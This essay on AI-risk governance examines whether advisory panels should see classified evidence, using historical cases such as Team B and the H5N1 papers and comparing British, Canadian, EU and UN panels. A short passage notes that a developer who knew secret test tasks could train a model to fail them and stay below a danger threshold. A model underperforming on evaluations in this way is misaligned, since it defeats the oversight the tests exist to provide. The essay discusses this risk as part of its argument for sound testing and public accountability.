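The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) states that the committee's members were chosen for their special competences and "with regard for appropriate balance". That sentence is standard in the Council's reports, but the membership supports it. Ann Caracristi had been deputy director of the NSA, and Benjamin Civiletti had been attorney general. Hellman, whose suggestions Denning had used to test Skipjack, had helped invent public-key cryptography and had publicly criticised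 the NSA since the 1970s. Other members came from banking, telecommunications and software companies.

Thirteen of the 16 members had security clearances and received classified briefings. The other three worked from public evidence. The cleared members concluded that the secret material did not change the arguments about policy, and said the public could reasonably debate encryption policy on an unclassified basis.

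They reached this view by separating operational decisions in particular cases, where classified details mattered, from the general direction of policy. An official deciding whether to let a company export one product to one country, for example, might need to know whose messages the NSA was reading there. But the main considerations for general policy were already public. Encryption protected banks, companies and private citizens, and it also made the work of police and intelligence agencies harder. The briefings added detail to those considerations but included no new one that would have changed the direction of policy.

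This finding was important because officials had often told critics of their encryption policy that knowing the secrets would change the critics' minds. Here 13 people had heard the secrets, including one who had helped run the NSA. An uncleared panel could only have guessed that the secrets were irrelevant.

The committee published its report in May 1996. It recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States. It wanted the government to relax export controls gradually but not abolish them. It also advised officials to try escrowed encryption for the government's own needs before promoting it aggressively to everyone else.

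The administration did not accept all this at once. It kept promoting versions of key escrow under the name "key recovery", and eased the export rules only towards the end of the decade. In the short term, the feared damage to wiretapping was hard to find. Blaze cites an official count of 3,194 legal wiretaps for the most recent year available in 2011. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never kept them from getting the evidence. Such cases became more common later, as phones and messaging services began to encrypt by default, so these figures don't settle the argument about long-term effects.

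Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed that the NSA had been secretly working to weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing technical standards. The public needed to know this to debate encryption policy, so the leaks are a harder test of the committee's finding. Much of the work apparently took place after 1996, so the committee could not have known about it. The finding applied only to what officials knew and disclosed to members at the time, and a later panel would have to judge again whether the public needed the classified information.

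### Team B and Soviet weapons

In 1976, the CIA agreed to give secret evidence to a group chosen because its members thought alike, unlike the 1996 committee, which brought together people who disagreed.

Each year the American intelligence agencies wrote a secret estimate of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. Some members of President Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers thought the recent estimates understated the threat. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved an experiment in which outside experts would read the same intelligence as the government's analysts and write a competing assessment.

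There were three outside panels. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. The name "Team B" now usually refers to the third, which was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary; Daniel Graham, who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people known to take a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

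The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, not just to deter one. It accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", which meant assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did.

The report stayed classified until 1992, but its main conclusions reached the newspapers before the end of 1976. Several members soon joined a public campaign for higher military spending. Readers learned that experts with access to secrets were alarmed, but could not examine their reasons.

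Some of the panel's forecasts were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but later estimates usually put the number for that year at about 235. The panel also suggested that the Soviet navy might have deployed a working way to detect submarines other than by sound, although the panel had found no evidence of one. The Soviet navy did fit some of its submarines with sensors for detecting the wakes of other submarines, but as far as public evidence shows, these never gave it a reliable way to find American missile submarines.

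The official estimates were also too high for much of this period. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. If the government's analysts were already overestimating, a panel that pushed them further in that direction made the forecasts worse. Historians disagree about how much influence the panel had, since the analysts were becoming more pessimistic in 1976 for their own reasons.

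Team B's defenders say critics judge it on the wrong question. Pipes argued in 1986 that his panel's task was to examine Soviet intentions and the CIA's methods, and that counting bombers was secondary. The agencies had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s, so it was reasonable to ask whether they still did. Soviet military writing discussed how to fight a nuclear war, and American analysts had sometimes dismissed it as propaganda. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan noted that views considered heresy when the panel put them forward soon became respectable in Washington.

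The criticism of mirror-imaging is the best part of this defence, because analysts should not assume that an opponent thinks as they do. But the panel went further and claimed to know what the opponent thought. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. Interviews after a defeat are imperfect evidence, since former officers may want to seem peaceful, but these give the panel's main conclusion little support.

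The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the experiment in 1978 and criticised the narrow range of opinion on the Pipes panel. The two technical panels, which also included outsiders and used secret evidence, caused much less controversy. Their questions were narrower, and members could argue with the CIA's analysts about measurements.

### The two influenza papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. In 2011, most of its voting members were scientists from outside government, joined by specialists in public health, law and security.

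That autumn the government asked the board about two papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had separately made altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The papers were unclassified, and the teams had submitted them to *Science* and *Nature*.

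The board read both papers in full and unanimously advised against publishing them as they stood. In December 2011 the government announced the board's recommendation that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials would try to find a way to give the missing parts to scientists who needed them.

Export controls and freedom of information law both made it hard to share the details with a chosen group, many of whom worked abroad, and nobody found a workable way to do it. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the participants, mostly influenza researchers, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

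The government then asked the biosecurity board to reconsider. At a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March, members read revised versions of the papers, questioned both authors and heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. They voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further revision.

The majority gave reasons the public could assess. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds, and they no longer thought the papers would immediately enable someone to cause harm. The government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research, which may have reassured some of them. The board did not disclose what the intelligence officials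 had said, so outsiders could not tell whether the secret evidence had changed any votes.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted in the minority on Fouchier's paper, wrote a letter, soon leaked, to the National Institutes of Health, which runs the board. He argued that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. He wrote that the board had heard from the two authors and others with a stake in such work, but not from disinterested experts who could have challenged them. He also dismissed the classified briefing as incomplete and of little use. The National Institutes of Health denied designing the meeting to favour publication.

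Osterholm had lost the vote, and the evidence about Fouchier's virus really had changed. But his complaint is hard to dismiss, because the officials who organised the closed meeting worked for the agency that had helped fund both experiments.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is known to have used either to cause harm. That is weak evidence that the majority was right, because years can pass without harm even when there is a small chance of catastrophe. The benefits are also hard to measure. Laboratories have used the mutations to interpret samples from birds, but scientists still dispute how much this has improved public health. The government remained uneasy and stopped funding some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017.

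### Scope, selection and later checking

The Skipjack reviewers were honest about the limits of their work, but officials still used it to answer complaints about the rest of the system. The same could easily happen to an AI panel. If its cleared members confirmed that the NSA had run its tests properly, a spokesperson might say that independent experts had approved the government's framework for frontier AI. The members could make this harder by stating in the main finding which parts of the framework they had not examined. Before they start, they could also insist on the right to correct officials in public.

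A panel close to the government can still reach the right answer. Several of the Skipjack reviewers had ties to the NSA or to the product, but their judgement of the cipher has stood up well. Whether a cipher has a shortcut is a technical question with a definite answer, so even a sympathetic reviewer can get it right. Team B had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted, and the evidence left much more room for the members' existing beliefs to influence their conclusions.

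A panel on AI would face both kinds of question. To find out whether a model took control of a simulated network in 31 of 50 runs, it would mostly need to check the NSA's records. It would also have to judge whether 20 successes is the right threshold, which depends on how much risk the country should accept. Like-minded members could get the threshold badly wrong without making a factual mistake, so the choice of members matters much more for that question.

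Outsiders were best able to check the Skipjack review, because five years later the government released the whole cipher and anyone with the right skills could attack it. The public had to wait 16 years for Team B's report, and Soviet leaders' intentions remained disputed even after the Soviet Union ended. Outsiders could read the influenza papers within months of the board's second vote, but not the intelligence briefing.

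For AI tests, the government could get closer to the Skipjack result by setting an early date to release the tasks and the records of each run. If the developer had kept a copy of the model, other researchers could then repeat the test. The model would probably be obsolete by then, but the public would still learn whether the cleared members had judged it well, and could decide how far to trust the next panel.

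Four cases are too few to show how often cleared outsiders get things right. They are also well known largely because people argued about them. If the evidence a panel saw stayed secret, the public could not check whether its advice was good or bad.

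## How do the United Kingdom, Canada, the EU and international panels handle it?

Few other governments have a law like FACA that makes advisory panels meet in public. Britain uses a code of practice instead, and its best-known reviews of secret evidence have come from members of Parliament or from a small team under a trusted lawyer. Canada also relies on parliamentarians to review secret evidence. The EU has a panel of AI experts who can read companies' confidential information, while the two international panels on AI work from published research.

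### Who can be cleared in Britain?

A British adviser needs a Security Check (SC) for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) for regular access to Top Secret. According to the UK government's *National security vetting*, DV is also compulsory for anyone who sees Top Secret codeword material, which has extra restrictions much like those on SCI. Investigators review a DV applicant's finances and talk to her referees. According to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, they also interview her, usually for about three hours, about subjects including her family, any past drug use, her hobbies and her general political views.

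The biggest difference from the American system is that Britain does not limit clearances to its own citizens. Officials consider an applicant's nationality and foreign ties, but UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* notes that "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". Residence matters more, because investigators need enough British records to check. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) put the required period at three to ten years, depending on the level, but said a shorter stay was not necessarily a bar. The *Careers* page of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing body, says applicants usually need at least two years of recent residence for SC and at least ten for DV.

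Suppose an Indian computer scientist moved to London four years ago. She could probably get SC clearance and read a Secret British test result, but she would probably have to wait another six years for DV clearance. An American agency could offer her limited access at most. If the test result came from the NSA, British officials would normally need American permission to show it to her.

In the United Kingdom, members of an advisory committee cannot apply for security clearance on their own, because applicants need a sponsor. If officials refuse them clearance, they might also find it hard to appeal. Employees and contractors can appeal within the organisation and then to an independent panel, but an unpaid committee member may not count as either.

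### A code instead of a statute

British government departments get much of their outside scientific advice from standing committees, which follow the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021). At a minimum, each committee should publish its work programme, agendas, minutes and annual report. It should normally publish its advice too, and record its reasons if it doesn't. Public meetings are optional, and minutes generally leave out who said what. FACA gives the public more, including drafts and advance notice of every meeting.

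The secretariat, usually made up of officials from the sponsoring department, should make sure members have any clearances they need. Sensitive material can go in an undisclosed annex to the minutes. A committee that gives secret advice should consider publishing it as soon as the reasons for secrecy allow. Officials who withhold information from the committee should give the chair their reasons, and the committee may list refused requests in its report. For example, if GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, refused to show a panel its AI tests, the panel could disclose the refused request in its public report.

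Under the British code, a department should not make announcements on subjects related to a committee's advice without clearance from the committee's chair and members. This provision would have helped the Skipjack reviewers, whose work American officials used to answer complaints about a system the reviewers hadn't finished examining.

The code is less helpful to dissenters. It says that reports should reflect significant disagreements, but that once the committee has settled on a position, or on majority and minority positions, members should support the outcome and avoid undermining the committee's authority. A member who thought officials had rigged a secret briefing, as Michael Osterholm did after the vote on the influenza papers, would find it hard to say so publicly.

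All of this is guidance. A committee can depart from the code for security reasons if the secretariat records why. A campaign group probably could not enforce the code in court the way EPIC enforced FACA, but it could request papers under Britain's Freedom of Information Act.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House then appoints its own members. Ministers cannot serve. The members choose their chair, and in 2020 they chose someone other than the former minister whom Downing Street reportedly wanted.

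The Act does not require members to have a clearance, but it limits what they can see. When the ISC asks GCHQ for information, the agency's director must provide it or report that a Secretary of State has refused. A minister can refuse if the information would reveal sources, methods or operations and national security requires keeping it from the committee. The same applies to information from a foreign government that doesn't consent to its disclosure, so the United States could in effect stop the ISC from reading an NSA test result that Britain already had. The committee also cannot examine a current operation unless the Prime Minister asks it to or the agencies volunteer the information.

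The ISC sends each report to the Prime Minister before publishing it. The committee must remove anything that the Prime Minister, after consulting it, considers harmful to the agencies' work, and must state in the report whether it has removed anything. It can send the excluded material to the Prime Minister separately.

The Intelligence and Security Committee is more open in practice than the Act requires. In a text held in the GUARDINT archive of oversight documents, it explained that agencies must show how publishing a passage would do damage before the committee agrees to delete it. The published report is otherwise the same as the classified one, so readers can see where text is missing. But the committee's *Reports* page mentions a few reports that do not go to Parliament.

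The Prime Minister's control over when a report is published can matter as much as the deletions. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for an election in early November, and it was published only in July 2020, after a new committee had formed.

GUARDINT's *Chapter 12* records that campaigners had complained about the committee's independence years earlier, objecting to the Prime Minister's power to nominate members, limit inquiries and delete text. These powers weaken a body that is supposed to oversee the government. They might matter less for a committee that studied the capabilities of AI models, because its findings would more often concern a company's product than a minister's mistakes. But few parliamentarians could tell whether GCHQ had tested a model properly.

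### David Anderson's four-person review

In 2015 the ISC regretted that it could not publish examples of how well bulk interception of communications worked, according to another chapter in the GUARDINT archive. In 2016 a lawyer managed to publish some examples.

In May 2016 Parliament was debating a bill that covered four "bulk" powers, which let the intelligence agencies collect large amounts of data, much of it about people they did not suspect of anything. The opposition wanted an independent check on whether the agencies needed these powers. That month the government gave the job to David Anderson, a barrister and the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had to finish before the House of Lords reached the relevant parts of the bill.

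Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, explained that DV took about six months, or four if officials hurried, so he had to recruit people who already had it. He chose three:

- Bob Nowill, a former director of technology and engineering at GCHQ
- Gordon Meldrum, a former intelligence director at the National Crime Agency
- Cathryn McGahey, a barrister who had represented the interests of suspects in cases that relied on secret intelligence

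The four read the classified evidence the agencies had given to the ISC and to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. They questioned about 85 intelligence officials, watched analysts at work, and asked whether other methods could have produced the same results. They also obtained internal documents in which the agencies discussed how useful the powers were. By early July, MI5 had spent more than 800 staff hours on the review and GCHQ more than 1,340.

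The agencies supplied some 60 detailed case studies, and four annexes to the report set out cases for each power. Anderson concluded that the agencies had proved an operational case for three. He found a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, hacking into equipment in bulk. The agencies had not yet used that power, so their examples were hypothetical.

The Prime Minister had the final say on what to publish. Anderson delivered the report on 7 August, and the government published it twelve days later without changes, redactions or a confidential annex, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016). Few of the American reports on secret evidence were published as quickly or as fully.

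Liberty (2021), a civil liberties group, objected that the need for existing clearances had restricted the choice of reviewers largely to people with current or recent ties to the state. Meldrum fits that description, having left the National Crime Agency only in 2015, but Nowill's post at GCHQ had ended by 2005. Anderson replied that nobody could challenge GCHQ on technical matters without knowing its secret systems, and that few people outside the agency had such knowledge. Both points seem partly right, and a government could address both by clearing a few independent experts before it needs them.

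Liberty also complained that the report did not test whether the powers were necessary. Anderson thought he had covered necessity by looking at alternatives. But ministers had excluded the question of whether the powers were proportionate, meaning whether their benefits justified the loss of privacy, and left that to Parliament. Because the agencies selected the case studies, they can show that a power sometimes worked but not how often it failed. Readers also could not see the files behind them. A panel on AI could reduce the selection problem by randomly choosing which test runs to examine.

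Anderson's only recommendation was a standing panel of independent academics and industry experts to advise on how new technology affected the agencies' powers. Parliament created a Technology Advisory Panel later that year. Anderson also persuaded the agencies to reveal that they already had two secret scientific advisory councils of outside experts. The councils' chairs agreed to the disclosure but did not want their names published.

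### What the AI Security Institute publishes

AISI tests models for the British government, often before release. It is part of a government department and has no outside members who deliberate and vote, so the code for advisory committees doesn't fit it well. No statute seems to require it to publish its results.

In February 2024, the institute said in an account of its approach to evaluations that it would publish selected results but leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would also keep details of its methods confidential, so that developers could not tailor their models to the tests. When it released its first results that May, it identified the five models only by colour.

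AISI has since become more specific. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the American centre, published in July 2026, named the model and reported how far it got through a simulated attack. The institute has also published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on its tests of many models. These publications give an advisory panel a good deal of evidence it can discuss in public. But AISI chooses which results to release, and outsiders don't know how many it has withheld or whether those are more worrying.

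AISI's recruitment rules are less restrictive than those of an American security agency. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, and some of its posts require no vetting. A foreign researcher may therefore help test a model without being allowed to read the most sensitive results.

### Canada's cleared parliamentarians

A 2017 statute created Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians. It has up to three senators and eight members of the House of Commons, no more than five of whom may belong to the governing party. The Prime Minister recommends the members, who cannot be ministers.

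Members of the Canadian committee must by law obtain a security clearance, unlike their British counterparts. They also take an oath and are bound to secrecy for life. Canadian parliamentarians can normally say what they like in Parliament without being prosecuted, but a committee member who revealed a secret there could not claim that immunity. A law professor challenged this rule as unconstitutional. Ontario's appeal court upheld it in 2024, and the professor took the case to the Supreme Court of Canada.

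The committee has a broad right to information from government departments. The exceptions include cabinet confidences, the identities of confidential sources and some police investigations. A minister can also withhold certain operational secrets whose disclosure would harm national security.

Reports go first to the Prime Minister, who can order the committee to remove legally privileged material and anything he believes would harm national security, defence or international relations. This power is wider than the British one, which covers only harm to the work of the agencies and similar bodies. The published version must show how much has changed and why. The committee marks simple deletions with asterisks and often replaces longer ones with a short summary so the text still makes sense.

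This can work badly when the public version omits what people most want to know. In a June 2024 report, the committee wrote that some parliamentarians had been "witting or semi-witting" participants in foreign states' efforts to interfere in Canadian politics, but the public version named nobody. Two party leaders with clearances then read the full report and described it very differently. Elizabeth May of the Greens was relieved and said it contained no list of disloyal MPs, while Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats was more alarmed than before. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, refused to get a clearance because he thought the secrecy rules would stop him from criticising the government.

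In January 2025, a judge who had led a public inquiry with access to the intelligence reported that she had found no evidence of traitors in Parliament. She also thought some of the committee's findings went further than the intelligence supported. The committee's members came from several parties and had all read the secret evidence, but that did not prevent the mistake. The public had little reason to believe either version until a second cleared body had checked the committee's work.

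### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. Under its implementing regulation of March 2025, the Commission selects up to 60 experts through an open call and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. The Commission reserved most of the places for people from the EU and a few closely associated countries, but other nationalities could apply.

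Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and their declarations of interests are public. These conditions would exclude most members of the current American PCAST. They also leave the panel with less first-hand knowledge of how companies build their newest models.

The Act partly makes up for this. The Commission can demand information from a company on the panel's behalf if the panel gives good reasons, and can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, but the Act does not require the AI Office to publish it.

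Members must keep confidential whatever they learn through this work, but neither the Act nor the regulation appears to require them to hold a security clearance. The Commission's general security rules would still apply if it wanted to show members classified information. Members would need a clearance from a national government to read documents marked "Confidentiel UE" or higher, but not those marked "Restreint UE", the lowest level.

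The panel may seldom need to see such documents. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties let a member state withhold information when it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. If French intelligence found that a model could attack power stations, France could warn the AI Office or keep the finding to itself. The panel can therefore learn a company's secrets much more easily than a government's.

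### Two panels without secrets

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the second full edition of a review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and several international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The writers' task is to summarise the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, without recommending policies. They work from sources they can cite and have no arrangement for reading classified material.

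AISI provides the report's secretariat, so some of the report's support staff work for an institute that has unpublished test results. But the writers cannot use those results unless AISI releases them.

The UN General Assembly agreed the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over US objections. They are to produce an annual report analysing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and their mandate covers only non-military matters.

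Neither panel's terms seem to forbid secret evidence outright, but neither gives members a right to see it or a way to get cleared. It is hard to imagine how they could. The UN panel has members from both the United States and China, so an NSA briefing for everyone would reveal secrets to a national of the country the NSA most wants to keep them from. If only the Americans were briefed, the other 38 members could not check what their colleagues had heard. An American member who already had a clearance could not use the classified information she knew, because her duty of secrecy would still apply on the panel.

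In the invented example of the American committee, both international panels could cite the laboratory's published result of 40 successes in 100 attempts, but not the NSA's 31 in 50 or the fact that the model had crossed a classified threshold. They would also miss any tests that AISI or the companies had kept private, and the UN panel would leave out military uses. If the secret evidence is more alarming than the public evidence, their reports will understate the danger, and the writers cannot know by how much.

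In return, anyone can follow their references. A Brazilian official who doubts a claim about cyberattacks can read the study behind it, which she could not do with a finding from the ISC or the Canadian committee. Relying on sources that anyone can read may be the only way experts from rival countries could sign the same report.

The table compares these bodies with Anderson's review and the British advisory committees.

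| Body | Access to secret evidence | Who controls publication | Who can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| British scientific advisory committees | Possible for members with the right clearance | The committee, within freedom of information and secrecy rules | Outside experts; few nationality limits, but residence matters for clearances |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Broad, but ministers can refuse | The Prime Minister can order deletions, which the committee marks | Nine parliamentarians; the 2013 Act requires no clearance |
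| Anderson review, 2016 | Agency files, staff and demonstrations | The Prime Minister, who published it whole | Anderson and three people of his choice, all already cleared |
| AI Security Institute | Its own tests, and classified material for vetted staff | The institute and the government | Government staff; almost any nationality for technical jobs |
| Canada's committee of parliamentarians | Broad, with exceptions in the statute | The Prime Minister can order deletions, which the committee must explain | Up to 11 parliamentarians, all cleared |
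| EU scientific panel | Companies' confidential information; classified material only under separate security rules | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Up to 60 experts independent of AI providers, mostly from the EU |
| *International AI Safety Report* | None arranged | The chair and writers | Experts from many countries; governments nominate the advisory panel |
| UN scientific panel | None arranged | The panel | 40 experts, at most two of any nationality |

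## Should a panel on AI risk take classified evidence at all?

The two international panels could hardly work from anything but published research. An American panel can either ask for the NSA's results and accept the conditions that come with them, or do without them and write a report that anyone can check.

Few people have argued directly about whether a panel on AI risk should take classified evidence. Critics of Executive Order 14409 mostly asked whether the government should keep its threshold for a covered frontier model secret, and said less about which outsiders should see it. Their arguments still apply to an advisory panel, as do those of a 1990s commission on government secrecy, whose two leaders disagreed about how much secrecy the country needed.

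### The secrecy commission of 1997

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which reported in 1997, was only the second inquiry into government secrecy that Congress had ordered by statute. The first had reported 40 years earlier. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, chaired the commission, and Representative Larry Combest, a Republican from Texas, was his deputy.

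In its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, the commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. The members accepted that some secrets save lives, but thought officials classified far too much. They proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Secrets would expire after ten years unless the agency renewed them. Congress never passed the law. Under the four conditions in the current executive order, an official who classifies the NSA's threshold has to consider what an enemy might gain from it, but doesn't have to weigh the public benefit of disclosing it.

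Combest supported most of the report, but he wrote in the *Vice Chairman's Foreword* that if the system had to lean one way, it should "err on the side of secrecy". He warned that skilled intelligence officers could sift through released documents and work out the methods behind them. The NSA could make the same objection to publishing its verdicts on AI models, because together they might reveal the threshold.

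### The case for access

The Federation of American Scientists wants outside research centres to take part in the government's testing, and five Democratic senators asked whether independent experts could join it. One reason to include outsiders is that the decisive fact may be secret.

In 1957 a panel of President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee wrote a Top Secret study known as the Gaither report. It warned that by 1959 the American bomber force might be almost completely vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. Eisenhower knew that photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no sign of a large missile build-up, but it is unclear whether the panel saw them. The "missile gap" that politicians argued about in the 1960 election turned out not to exist.

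The panel had access to secrets but not to those photographs, which it needed, so the case also shows that a clearance doesn't guarantee access to the relevant evidence. A panel that has seen some of the secret evidence may be as wrong as one that has seen none, and more confident. Before accepting a briefing, a panel on AI should ask for a list of the relevant evidence, including any that officials won't let the panel see.

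Access also lets a panel test what officials claim. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that White House officials told WIRED that month that Anthropic could release its restricted models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around their safeguards. Security experts replied that this might be impossible. They could object without a clearance because they knew the standard. When a standard is secret, only people who have read it can object in this way.

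One argument against taking classified evidence is that publishing the standard would do more good than showing it to a few advisers. Another is that there may not be much to read. According to Lau and colleagues, Dean Ball, who was the main author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the rules for getting approval kept changing and that even the administration didn't know what they were. He said this before officials finished their framework in August. If the rules are still unsettled, a cleared panel would have no fixed threshold to assess, though that would be well worth reporting.

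Finally, officials may ignore advisers who haven't seen the classified evidence. Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* describes a survey of 1,000 Cubans in the spring of 1960 that found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. The researchers gave their results to US government agencies. A year later the United States backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that was supposed to set off an uprising against Castro, but none came. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified.

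Opponents of access could say that agencies are wrong to dismiss advisers without clearances, and that advisers who get clearances to be taken seriously only encourage this. That is probably right in the long run, but a panel with a few months to report has to persuade current officials. The cleared members of the 1996 cryptography committee could tell officials that the classified information didn't change the argument, and nobody could dismiss their view on the grounds that they hadn't heard it.

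### The case against access

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that people can't easily contest a decision when they don't know the reasons for it. She adds that even a model's developers may not learn its score if they have no clearance. Cleared advisers would also struggle to contest a decision, because they couldn't publicly explain why they thought the threshold was too high.

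They can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance what they will be free to say. De Mooy would let officials classify specific technical findings, but not the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. People may also tolerate some secrecy if they know the reason for it. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, a survey experiment, respondents generally disliked secret talks, but objected less when the secrecy protected sensitive information than when it helped a government avoid criticism at home.

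A second objection is that uncleared experts can't correct the panel's mistakes. About 100 people worked on the Gaither report, but few were economists, and the panel told Eisenhower that the Soviet economy was growing 50% faster than the American one. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, asked for the report's release, but it stayed Top Secret until 1973. Outside economists might have caught the error, but they might also have shared it, since critics later accused academic economists of missing the Soviet decline too, as *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance* (2018) recounts.

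Computer security offers better evidence for outside checking. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designers who rely on secrecy tend to miss flaws that outsiders would have found. Hall and his co-authors concede that hiding a well-built system can make it somewhat harder to attack.

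A test of an AI model needs more secrecy than a cipher does, because a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold. But that reason applies only while the NSA still uses the tasks, and it doesn't justify keeping secret how officials chose the threshold.

Cleared advisers also depend on the agency that briefs them. In the 1940s, the US Army's VENONA project began to decode Soviet messages about spying in the United States. According to Moynihan, nobody told the CIA about it until 1952, and there is no firm evidence that anyone told President Truman. If officials could keep that from a president, they could keep an embarrassing test result from a part-time adviser. Since *Cummock*, cleared members have had a right to the papers their panel relied on, but this doesn't help if the agency never mentioned a paper to the panel. Congress could give a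 panel the right to demand documents, as it did for the 9/11 Commission.

The last worry is that members will believe secret evidence because it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In one, people read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified. According to *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, most people thought that paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever it was.

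The experiments concerned foreign policy, and people who test AI models for a living may be harder to impress. The cryptographers and former officials of 1996 weren't overawed by what they heard. Still, a panel could easily guard against the effect by having members write down their view of the threshold before the briefing and explain any change afterwards.

### Four arrangements

A panel can try to get some of the benefits of access to classified evidence without all of the drawbacks. The simplest arrangement is no access. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern frontier AI. They published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and finished in June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew on published research, historical cases and simulations, so readers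 could follow the whole argument. But they also complained that AI companies disclosed too little in key areas, so a panel like theirs lacks some commercial evidence as well as classified evidence.

At the other extreme, every member has a clearance and hears everything the agency provides. In between, an open panel can send a cleared subgroup to read the classified evidence and report back, as the hypothetical committee on AI cyber risk did.

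An open panel could instead have outside reviewers check the classified evidence. The panel would write its report from public evidence and list the factual claims that its advice depends on. Two or three cleared specialists would then compare each claim with the classified evidence and answer "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell". No AI panel seems to have tried this, but the Skipjack review worked a little like it. Officials later used that review to defend parts of the system that the reviewers hadn't examined, which would be harder to do if each answer were attached to an exact sentence.

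| Arrangement | What the public can verify | Who can serve | How fast it can work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classified access | All the evidence and reasoning | Anyone, including foreign experts | Starts at once; California took nine months | It misses a secret fact that would have changed its advice |
| Fully cleared panel | Only what officials release | People who have clearances or can get them | Weeks if all are already cleared; otherwise about five to eight months on average for Top Secret | Members share the agency's assumptions and nobody outside can tell |
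| Open panel with a cleared subgroup | The public evidence, the open debate and the votes | Anyone on the panel; cleared members in the subgroup | Public work starts at once, but the final vote waits for the subgroup | Uncleared members defer to colleagues they can't check |
| Open panel with separate cleared reviewers | The public evidence and reasoning, and the reviewers' answers | Anyone on the panel; a few cleared specialists as reviewers | Starts at once; checking and declassifying the answers takes extra time | Reviewers check the listed claims and miss what the panel didn't think of |

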